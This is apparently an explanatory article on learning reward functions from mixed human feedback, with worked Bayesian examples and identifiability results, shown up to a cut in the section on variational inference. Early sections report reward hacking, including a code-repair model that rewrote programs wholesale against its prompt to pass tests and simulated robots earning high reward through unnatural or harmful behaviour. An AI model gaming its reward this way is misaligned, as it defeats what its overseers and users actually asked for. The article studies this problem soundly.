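# Learning one reward function from several kinds of human feedback

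## Reward learning and the main kinds of human feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a reward function from human feedback. The reward function scores behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour people want more. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses trial and error to find behaviour that scores well. Researchers have used reward learning on robot arms, simulated bodies and video games. Companies use it to train chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

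People can give feedback in several forms. They can demonstrate the task while the machine records it, pick the better of two attempts, correct the machine when it goes wrong, or score its behavior. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on any single kind of feedback can leave parts of the reward undetermined, which is the reason for combining several. Their method, *MAVRL*, learns from four kinds at once.

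In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one drive from home to the station. For a language model, one written answer is a trajectory. A reward is the score for a single step, like the point a driving examiner takes off for a missed mirror check, and a trajectory's reward is the sum over its steps. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as taking the ring road unless it is jammed.

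### Why learn a reward function instead of writing one

A programmer could write the reward function by hand. For a self-driving car, it might add points for progress and subtract them for collisions. But it is hard to decide what to include and how much each item should count.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well experts do at this. They took published reward functions for self-driving cars and worked out the scores of two trips. In one the car stays parked. In the other it drives well until it crashes halfway. Nine of the reward functions allowed the calculation, and under seven of them the crash scored higher. They then asked how rare collisions would have to be before driving scored as well as staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17. (One of the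 nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They set some weights, trained a policy, watched it, and adjusted the weights. A reward tuned this way fits the situations in which the designer tuned it, but may not fit others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make the same point with the example of terrain the designer never had in mind. They propose treating a hand-written reward only as evidence about what the designer wants.

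Language models can now write reward code that often outperforms code written by humans, but someone still has the difficult job of deciding what counts as success. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of policies that such systems had produced. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much reward. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Only two people rated the videos, but these cases were easy to judge.

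Text has the same problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a language model to repair faulty Python programs and rewarded it only when the repaired program passed its tests. The prompt told the model not to rewrite everything from scratch. The model learned to do so anyway, which passes the tests but leaves the programmer with code they no longer recognise. The reward could include a penalty for each changed word, but readability and tone are harder to put into a formula.

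People can often recognise good behaviour when they see it, even when it is hard to specify a reward for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from a robot's sensor readings. They had people compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

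A reward learner (a system that estimates a reward function from feedback) needs a model of how people produce that feedback. If that model is wrong, the system can infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### The main feedback types

A feedback type is a kind of human signal, and the teacher is the person or system that supplies it. Five types come up again and again:

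- A demonstration is an example of the task done by a person, such as a parent parking the car while a learner watches.
- A comparison, or preference, is a judgment of which of two trajectories is better. A commuter who has tried both roads to work and prefers the one by the river has made a comparison.
- A correction is a person's change to a trajectory that the machine proposed or was carrying out, like a driving instructor's hand on the wheel.
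- A rating is a score for a single trajectory, such as the stars a passenger gives after a taxi ride.
- A stop signal halts the machine without showing what it should have done. The instructor's foot on the second brake pedal is one.

With a language model, a demonstration is an answer that a person wrote, a comparison is a choice between two answers, and a correction is an edit to a draft.

Demonstrations require time and skill from the teacher, but comparisons don't. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) find that comparisons are also generally easier to give than ratings, because the second trajectory provides a baseline that a single rating lacks. However, each comparison carries little information. Stop signals are so sparse that Kaufmann and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to other types of feedback.

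### A delivery robot with three routes

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain the types with a robot that has to get past a rug. A smaller version of their problem is easy to work through by hand. A delivery robot can reach a customer by three routes. Route A takes 2 minutes and crosses 3 rug tiles, route B takes 4 minutes and crosses 1, and route C takes 7 minutes and crosses none. The customer dislikes both waiting and wheel marks on the rug, so

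reward = −minutes − w × tiles,

where w is the number of minutes the customer would wait to spare one tile. The robot knows everything except w. It considers three values possible, 0, 1 and 4, and holds them equally likely.

| Route | Minutes | Rug tiles | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −4 | −5 | −8 |
| C | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

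Route A is best for a customer who does not care about the rug. Routes A and B tie at w = 1. Route C is best at w = 4, but it beats B by only one point.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a choice. The person picks an option c from a choice set, meaning the options they are assumed to have chosen among, and tends to pick options with higher reward:

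P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in the choice set.

This is the noisy-choice model, also known as the Boltzmann model. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. The choice is random at β = 0, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability of picking the higher-reward option approaches 100%. For a customer with w = 0 choosing between routes A and B, the probability of picking A is 50% at β = 0, 88% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3. Choosing β is itself hard, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) presents evidence that setting it too high is particularly harmful.

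Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. The distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) has this exponential form, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

The argument covers only one kind of error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of noisy choice are plausible, and that noise alone does not explain all the ways people fail to act optimally. A customer who always forgets that the rug exists makes a systematic error, which no value of β describes. The model is still standard in RLHF, usually with a single fixed β, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

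A comparison has a choice set of two. The formula then reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of first − reward of second))).

The predicted choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The plain model predicts very few errors when the gap is large. At β = 1, for example, a customer with w = 4 mistakenly picks A over B about once in 400 times. Real people misclick and lose attention more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which raises the error rate in this example to about 5%.

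A demonstration has a much larger choice set, which contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The delivery robot has only three routes, but a robot that makes twenty moves, with four directions open at each, has about a trillion trajectories, and in continuous spaces the set can be infinite. A common way to handle this is to treat the demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time, and to score each action by the best total reward still attainable after taking it. Baur and colleagues model demonstrations this way, as do Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

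The other types of feedback need one more step, because a push or button press is not a trajectory and has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues map each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, which they call grounding. For a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. Each push maps to the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point while its ends stay fixed. Larian and colleagues use a simpler version that treats a correction as a comparison, with the corrected trajectory preferred to the original. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can move objects in the scene instead of pushing the robot.

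Jeon and colleagues treat a stop signal as a choice between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot freezes where it is, and doing nothing to the trajectory it was about to complete. Baur and colleagues also use the timing of the stop. In their model, the chance of a stop at each moment rises with the accumulated gap between what the robot did and the best it could have done, and older mistakes can count for less.

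Ratings fit the scheme least well. Baur and colleagues assume that a person perceives a trajectory's reward with some noise and reports which of several bands, possibly of unequal width, it falls into. If a customer with w = 4 gives two stars to any reward between −10 and −6, routes B and C will each most likely get two stars, and the ratings will not show the difference between them. Simple praise and blame may be relative rather than absolute. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner relative to what they had expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected trajectory over the actual one.

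### From prior to posterior

Given a model of how people choose, the learner can infer the reward function from their feedback. It starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each candidate reward function before any feedback. In the robot example, the prior is one third for each value of w. The likelihood is the probability of the observed feedback if a given candidate were the true reward function. The learner multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the feedback.

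Suppose β = 1 and the customer endorses route B, either by preferring it to A in a comparison or by walking it as a demonstration.

| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood of preferring B to A | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Posterior after the comparison | 7% | 31% | 62% |
| Likelihood of demonstrating B | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Posterior after the demonstration | 14% | 55% | 31% |

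The customer favoured the same route both times, but the robot's best guess should be w = 4 after the comparison and w = 1 after the demonstration. In the demonstration, a customer who cared enough about the rug for w = 4 could have walked route C, but this customer did not.

This also shows that the inference depends heavily on the choice set. If the customer had never heard of route C, the demonstration was really a choice between A and B, and the comparison's posterior is the right one. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may assume the wrong choice set for a demonstration, since nobody observes the real one and the learner has to assume something.

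A robot may well receive demonstrations in training, corrections once it is at work and then a stop signal. There are four main ways to combine this feedback. The first is to multiply the likelihoods of all the feedback into a joint likelihood, which gives the learner a single posterior. The second is to convert everything to comparisons, or to longer orderings from better to worse, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) does. The third is to train a separate reward model on each feedback type and average their scores, although Baur and colleagues object that the scores may not share a scale. The fourth is to use the types in sequence. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual order, in which demonstrations initialize the reward model and another type, such as comparisons, refines it.

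## What each feedback type leaves undetermined, and what combining resolves

More feedback of the same kind can settle some of what is unknown about a reward function, but the rest can be settled only by a different kind of feedback. For example, suppose the delivery robot's customer always takes the best route, and let w be any number instead of just 0, 1 or 4. Route A is best if w is below 1, route B if w is between 1 and 3, and route C if w is above 3. A customer who walks route B has shown that w lies between 1 and 3. Seeing the customer walk it a thousand more times wouldn't narrow that range, because customers with w = 1.5 and w = 2.5 would both take route B every time.

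Reward ambiguity is the set of reward functions that a type of feedback cannot distinguish, however much of it the learner collects. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it for infinite feedback, where two reward functions belong to the same set if they would produce exactly the same data. Every possible piece of feedback has the same likelihood under both, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. A reward function is partially identifiable if feedback can narrow it down only to such a set.

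Uncertainty from too little data is different, because more feedback reduces it. Suppose the customer's choices are noisy, with β = 1. A customer with w = 1.5 chooses B over A 73% of the time, and one with w = 2.5 does so 95% of the time. One choice is weak evidence about which customer the robot is serving, but a few hundred would settle it.

### Constants, scale and β

Adding 10 points to the reward of every route doesn't change the probability of any choice, because the noisy-choice model depends only on differences in reward. With language models, the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, since people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. For example, adding 5 points to every answer to a tax question and none to answers to gardening questions doesn't change how likely people are to prefer one answer over another in these comparisons.

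Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that comparisons alone don't determine a unique best-fitting reward function, but that they do once the reward of one reference action is known. If "I don't know" has a reward of 0 and people prefer another answer to it 88% of the time, then at β = 1 that answer's reward is about 2. The learner must actually know the reference reward, however. Assuming that "I don't know" has a reward of 0 on every prompt would also make the solution unique, but it would be incorrect, because "I don't know" is a poor answer to a simple sum and a good one to a question about next week's lottery numbers.

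Scale is harder to determine, because the noisy-choice formula contains β and the reward only as a product. If a customer picks A over B 88% of the time, the gap in reward could be 2 with β = 1, or 20 with β = 0.1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same problem in games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless player with a lot at stake.

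The delivery robot avoids this problem only because its reward formula subtracts exactly one point per minute. Other methods need a similar convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the reward weights to add up to 1. Virk and colleagues instead fix the overall size of the weights, and they tested the effect of getting that size wrong. In simulated games with eight reward features, they assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. Their estimates of scale and of the players' randomness were off by the same factor, but they estimated the relative importance of the features about equally well every time.

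A learner can estimate a teacher's β only if it already knows the rewards of some options, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. But *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that if two teachers judge the same pair of options, the learner can find the ratio of their β values without knowing the rewards. For example, if one teacher picks the better option 88% of the time and the other 73%, the first teacher's β is about twice the second's.

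### Potential-based shaping

Rewards can also move between the steps of a trajectory without affecting which trajectory is best. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. States that end the task have a potential of 0.

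In an example building, a robot can be in one of three states: the depot, the hall or the customer's door. It can go from the depot to the customer directly or through the hall. In this example, γ = 1, and the potential is 4 at the depot, 10 in the hall and 0 at the customer's door.

| Move | Old reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to hall | −1 | 10 − 4 = +6 | +5 |
| Hall to customer | −2 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −12 |
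| Hall back to depot | −1 | 4 − 10 = −6 | −7 |
| Depot to customer | −5 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −9 |

The route through the hall used to score −3 and now scores −7, while the direct route went from −5 to −9. Both totals fall by 4, the depot's potential, so the route through the hall is still better by 2 points. The robot also cannot accumulate bonuses by entering the hall repeatedly, because it loses the bonus each time it leaves. A round trip from the depot to the hall and back scores −2 under both reward functions.

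Anyone reading the new reward function would still conclude that the customer likes having the robot in the hall, and the choice between the two routes cannot correct that impression.

### Places and outcomes that feedback misses

If a robot cannot get into the basement, no trajectory goes there, so the basement can have any reward. The reward is almost as unconstrained in a place that the robot could reach but a perfect demonstrator avoids, because it only has to be low enough to make staying away the right choice. In a simulated grid, Baur and colleagues found that demonstrations left the reward undetermined in this way across large regions.

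Demonstrations also can't show how a customer values each possible result of a chance event. Suppose a faulty lift takes the robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. The customer might lose nothing if the robot ends up on the first floor and 4 points if it ends up on the second, or lose 2 points on either floor. The average is −2 in both cases, and a demonstrator deciding whether to use the lift considers only the average. Asking the customer to compare a ride that ended on the first floor with one that ended on the second can distinguish the two cases.

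### What each type leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out these sets for the standard models of feedback. They assume unlimited data, a single environment with finitely many states, and a known β wherever choices are noisy. "Perfect" below means that the person never makes a mistake.

| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any reward function with the same best actions in the states the demonstrator visits |
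| Noisy demonstrations | Shaping, the split of reward between chance outcomes, and moves out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and moves out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | At least everything the noisy version leaves open, plus positive scaling |
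| Perfect comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and the rewards of impossible moves |
| The exact total reward of each trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at all starting states, and moves out of reach |

The entry for perfect demonstrations also requires assuming that the demonstrator takes each action tied for best at least some of the time. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any demonstration, because it makes every action equally good.

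Choices from people who make mistakes can narrow down the reward function more than choices from people who don't. A customer who never makes mistakes always chooses B over A whether w is 1.5 or 2.5, so those choices can't distinguish the two values. Noisy customers choose the worse option more often when the gap in reward is small, so their error rates show how large the gap is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people misclicked equally often on every pair, their errors would show nothing about the size of the gap.

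Asking people about gambles can reveal the size of a reward gap without relying on their mistakes. A customer with w = 2 is indifferent between route C and a coin flip between A and B. A customer with w = 2.5 would give up C for the gamble only if the chance of getting B were at least 83%. Skalse and colleagues show that perfect answers to such questions leave only three things undetermined: the reward's scale, shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and the rewards of unreachable moves. The method assumes that people judge gambles by their average reward, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research showing that people are often sensitive to risk.

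### When a second feedback type helps

Combining sources leaves open only the reward functions that all of them allow. The perfect customer's demonstration of route B showed only that w is between 1 and 3. Of the two routes the customer didn't take, A beats C only if w is below 1.67. If the customer says they prefer C, that comparison narrows w to between 1.67 and 3, ruling out a third of the range.

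Asking the customer to compare A with B would have added no information, because their choice of B from all three routes already showed that they preferred it to A.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two sources leaves less undetermined than either alone if each can separate some reward functions that the other cannot. Adding a second source changes nothing if the first can already separate everything that the second can. They also find that, within a single environment, most sources leave similar things undetermined. For example, if the reward depends only on the state and the action, noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave the same ambiguity. In the building with the hall, this happens because a customer who demonstrates a route from the depot and one who compares two routes from the depot are both responding to the same 2-point gap.

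Comparing fragments can distinguish the original reward function from the shaped one. Suppose the customer sees one clip of the robot moving from the depot into the hall and another that ends before it has moved. Under the original reward function, the clips score −1 and 0, so at β = 1 the customer prefers the move 27% of the time. Under the shaped one, they score +5 and 0, and the figure is 99%. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues used are also fragments. However, if all the clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step still doesn't change the preferences.

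The result also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Someone might instead judge it by regret, which is how much the robot has lost compared with the best it could have done. The robot loses nothing by moving into the hall, which is on the best route, and nothing in a clip where it has not moved yet. The customer would then be indifferent between the clips whichever reward function was true, so the comparison would no longer separate the reward functions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) nevertheless cites earlier work which found that, overall, the regret model has better identifiability properties than adding up rewards.

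These results assume unlimited feedback. With only fifty demonstrations, comparisons may still help a great deal by reducing the uncertainty that comes from limited data, even if they leave the same ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues leave for future work how much information about the reward a small dataset of each type contains.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Another way to reduce ambiguity is to keep the feedback type and change the environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start by counting how much of the reward function a single noisy demonstrator leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The demonstrator's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state. On a grid of 100 squares with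 four possible moves, even unlimited demonstrations supply only 300 independent numbers to determine 400 rewards.

The numbers that demonstrations leave undetermined correspond to the value of being in each state. The demonstrator's choice of action reflects both its immediate reward and the value of where it leads, and the learner sees only their combined effect. Cao and colleagues prove that for any set of state values, exactly one reward function fits the demonstrations.

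A second environment can separate the two effects. For example, the door to the hall might be jammed in another building, so that a robot that tries it stays in the depot. If the learner attaches rewards to actions, as Cao and colleagues do, trying the door has the same reward in both buildings. Under the original reward function, each try loses the robot 1 point, so it should take the direct way. Under the shaped one, each try earns 5 points, so the robot should keep trying the door forever. An expert who takes the direct way in the second building therefore rules out the shaped reward function, which no demonstration in the first building could do.

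Cao and colleagues show that two experts with the same reward function can be enough to recover it up to an added constant. The experts must act in sufficiently different environments or, in some cases, just discount the future differently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when the same change to the reward function amounts to shaping in both environments. Cao and colleagues add that, in practice, the environments should not be too similar, because small errors in the estimated action probabilities could then cause large errors in the reward.

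*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a researcher can run before collecting any demonstrations. Two experts give a set of linear equations whose unknowns are the value of each state to each expert. With n states, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. A 100-square grid passed when the robot slipped to a random neighbouring square 20% of the time in one expert's version and 40% in the other's. It also passed when the two versions differed only in the discount factor.

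Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many experts there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. A customer may hate rain, but the robot cannot change the weather, so a penalty for rainy days would never affect its choices.

Restricting the reward function can make it easier to identify. In a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest, where productivity rises and falls on its own, data from two experts was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward function. It was enough to identify the reward exactly when Rolland and colleagues assumed a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment). The delivery robot's reward function is restricted in a similar way, to minutes and rug tiles. If the customer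 also cares about noise, no value of w will be right.

### When leftover ambiguity matters

If the robot stays in the building where it learned, the leftover ambiguity often does no harm. It goes through the hall under both the original and the shaped reward function. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the sources they studied, including noisy comparisons and every kind of demonstration in the table, are enough to compute the best policy in a fixed environment.

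Even error-free comparisons may show only the order of the options, which can be too little information to choose between them when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a customer ranks route A above B and B above C, and a new route turns out like A half the time and like C the other half. The ranking does not show whether the new route is better than B.

Scale can matter too, even though doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. In RLHF, developers usually train the language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting too far from a reference model. Zeng and colleagues' equations for this step imply that doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

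The remaining ambiguity can cause serious failures when the environment changes. A robot that learned the shaped reward function in the first building would work perfectly there but get stuck pushing at the jammed door in the second. Attaching rewards to outcomes instead of actions does not solve this, because the outcome of trying the door and staying in the depot never occurred in the first building, so no feedback from there constrains its reward.

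Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for demonstrations, assuming that rewards can depend on where an action leads. If an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits all the old demonstrations and gives the action that average reward. This is a worst case, and the reward function the learner ends up with depends on its prior or, for a neural network, on how the network tends to generalise.

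Rolland and colleagues show when a reward function learned from demonstrations can safely be used in a new environment. If demonstrations in the new environment would not narrow down the reward function any further, then every reward function that fits the old demonstrations leads to the best policy there too. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the robot around, with each expert acting under a different pattern of wind. Experts beyond the fourth did not narrow down the reward function any further, and it was never fully identifiable. A policy trained on the recovered reward function was still optimal under a new pattern of wind.

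## Joint inference with one likelihood per feedback type

The most direct way to combine feedback types is to give each its own likelihood and multiply. Jeon and colleagues write the rule for any mixture of feedback:

P(reward function | all feedback) ∝ P(reward function) × P(feedback 1 | reward function) × P(feedback 2 | reward function) × …

The formula uses ∝, which means "is proportional to", because the learner still has to rescale the products so that they add up to one. Each likelihood can have its own choice set and β, so the learner can use demonstrations and comparisons in the same calculation.

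Suppose the delivery robot's customer walks route B and later says that route C is better than B. With β = 1 for both, the calculation goes like this:

| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood of demonstrating B | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Posterior after the demonstration | 14% | 55% | 31% |
| Likelihood of preferring C to B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Posterior after both | 2% | 22% | 76% |

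The posterior after the demonstration is the prior for the comparison. Taking the comparison first would give the same final row, because the order of multiplication does not matter.

None of the three candidates explains both pieces of feedback without a mistake. A customer with w = 1 must have misjudged a gap of 2 points when comparing B with C. A customer with w = 4 must have walked a route 1 point worse than the best one. The smaller mistake is more likely, so the robot's best guess moves to w = 4.

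### When one piece of feedback depends on another

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, meaning that someone who knew the reward function could not predict one piece any better by looking at another. Suppose the customer's app asks about B and C twice, and the customer repeats the first answer from memory. The second answer contains no new information, but a robot that multiplies in its likelihood will raise the probability of w = 4 from 76% to 95%.

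Treating physical corrections as independent can lead the learner to the wrong reward function. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. Nine people pushed the arms towards the correct side, but they could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag and the next one restored its shape. On its own, the first push suggests that the bag's shape doesn't matter. A learner that treated the pushes as independent picked the correct reward function out of three candidates 31% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A learner with one likelihood for the whole sequence did so 82% of the time. That likelihood adds up the rewards of the trajectories after each push, subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, and compares the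 total with the best that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have achieved.

In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) found the same pattern when ten people corrected a robot arm. The learned rewards were more accurate when the model let each correction build on the earlier ones.

Scores can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people watched a virtual dog walk between tiles and scored each step with a slider. They tended to score a step positively if the dog had behaved badly before, and negatively otherwise.

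The product also leaves out the person's choice of feedback type. A customer who presses the stop button could have nudged the robot instead, and Jeon and colleagues argue that this choice is itself evidence about the reward. They model it as another noisy choice, which the person makes before giving any feedback.

### Four likelihoods

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, multiplies likelihoods for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. For comparisons it uses the Bradley–Terry model.

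For demonstrations it scores each step by its action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The likelihood has one factor for each step:

P(action a in state s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over every available action b.

In the building with the depot and the hall, going to the hall has an action value of −3 under the original reward function (−1 for that move and −2 for the next one), and going directly to the customer has an action value of −5. At β = 1, the demonstrator therefore chooses the hall with probability 0.88. From the hall, going on to the customer has an action value of −2 and going back to the depot has an action value of −4, so the demonstrator goes on to the customer with probability 0.88. The likelihood of the whole demonstration is the product of these two probabilities, about 0.78.

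Ratings need cutpoints, which are the borders between one score and the next. The person perceives the trajectory's reward R with some noise, so if ψ₁ is the border between one star and two, and ψ₂ the border between two and three, then

P(two stars) = F(ψ₂ − R) − F(ψ₁ − R), where F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)).

Suppose the borders are again at −10 and −6 and the customer gives route B two stars. The likelihoods of that rating are 0.12 for w = 0, 0.26 for w = 1 and 0.76 for w = 4. Updating the posterior from the table with these likelihoods raises the probability of w = 4 from 76% to 91%.

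Ratings can determine the absolute level of the rewards, which comparisons can't. Adding 10 points to every route's reward would move every route into a higher band and so change its rating. But this works only if the cutpoints between bands are known. If the learner has to estimate them too, adding 10 points to both the rewards and the cutpoints leaves the probability of every rating unchanged.

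The likelihood for stops depends on accumulated error. At each step, the error is the gap between the best available action value and the value of the action the robot took. The learner adds up the errors so far, multiplying each by ρ for every step that has passed since. With ρ = 1 the person never forgets a mistake, while with ρ = 0.1, the value in Baur and colleagues' simulations, a mistake counts for a tenth as much one step later. The chance of a stop at a given step, provided that the person has not stopped the robot already, is the hazard:

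hazard = 1 − exp(−k × accumulated error),

where k measures how strict the person is.

Suppose the robot goes back and forth between the depot and the hall, with k = 0.1 and ρ = 1. Only its returns to the depot are errors, of 2 points each.

| Step | Move | Accumulated error | Hazard | Chance that the stop comes at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot to hall | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Hall to depot | 2 | 18% | 18% |
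| 3 | Depot to hall | 2 | 18% | 15% |
| 4 | Hall to depot | 4 | 33% | 22% |

The last column is the hazard multiplied by the chance that the person let all the earlier steps pass. If the person has not stopped the robot after four steps, that is also evidence, and its likelihood is 45%. A reward function under which the robot had made no errors would give the same observation a likelihood of 100%.

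Stops, like demonstrations, cannot distinguish a reward function from a version of it changed by potential-based shaping, no matter how many are collected. Shaping changes all the action values in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

### Why exact inference is out of reach

The delivery robot needs only nine rewards, for three routes under three values of w. Hoegerman and Losey call the general problem doubly intractable because it contains two sums that are too large to compute. The denominator of the noisy-choice formula is a sum over everything the person could have done. The learner also has to sum over every possible reward function to make the posterior add up to one. On a grid of 100 squares, even if each square's reward had only ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ reward functions.

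Some methods leave out the first sum. For the customer's demonstration of route B, they would compare exp(−4), exp(−5) and exp(−8) and get a posterior of 72%, 27% and 1%, when it should be 14%, 55% and 31%. Routes A and B both get their highest scores if the customer doesn't care about the rug, and the denominator accounts for this. Another shortcut replaces the sum with its largest term, which gives a much closer posterior of 9%, 67% and 24%. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error disappears as β grows, because a near-perfect demonstrator almost always picks the best option.

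### Sampling

The oldest way around the second sum is to draw samples from the posterior without ever computing all of it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Hoegerman and Losey build on, works as follows:

1. Start with any candidate reward function.
2. Propose another one close to it.
3. Divide the posterior probability of the new candidate by that of the old one. The sum over all reward functions appears in both, so it cancels.
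4. If the ratio is above 1, move to the new candidate. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Repeat many times, and count how often each candidate comes up.

In the posterior from the first table, w = 4 is 3.5 times as probable as w = 1, so a sampler at w = 1 always accepts a proposal to move to w = 4. It accepts the reverse proposal only 28% of the time. In the long run it spends 76% of its time at w = 4, which matches that value's posterior probability.

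The sum over what the person could have done differs for each reward function, so it does not cancel. Hoegerman and Losey therefore have the sampler generate an artificial trajectory for each proposed reward function, one that a person with that reward function might have given. Including this trajectory in the ratio makes the remaining sums cancel. In three simulated robot tasks, this method produced more accurate rewards than any of the shortcuts, and ignoring the denominator produced the least accurate ones.

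Likelihoods based on action values also require extra computation. To find the action values for a proposed reward function, the learner has to work out the best behaviour under it, which is a whole reinforcement learning problem. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that solving this problem can take hours with a neural network, and that a sampler would have to solve it thousands of times.

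Calculating rewards from action values takes much less computation than the reverse. The learner finds the reward for a move by subtracting the (discounted) value of the best next action from the value of the move. In the building, moving to the hall is worth −3 and the best action from there is worth −2, so the reward for the move is −1. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces a sampler that proposes action values and calculates the rewards from them. Sampling is still slow in large environments.

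### How MAVRL approximates the posterior

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts one of them until it is as close as possible to the posterior. It can't measure the distance directly, since it doesn't know the posterior, so it maximises the evidence lower bound instead:

lower bound = average log-likelihood of the feedback − divergence from the prior.

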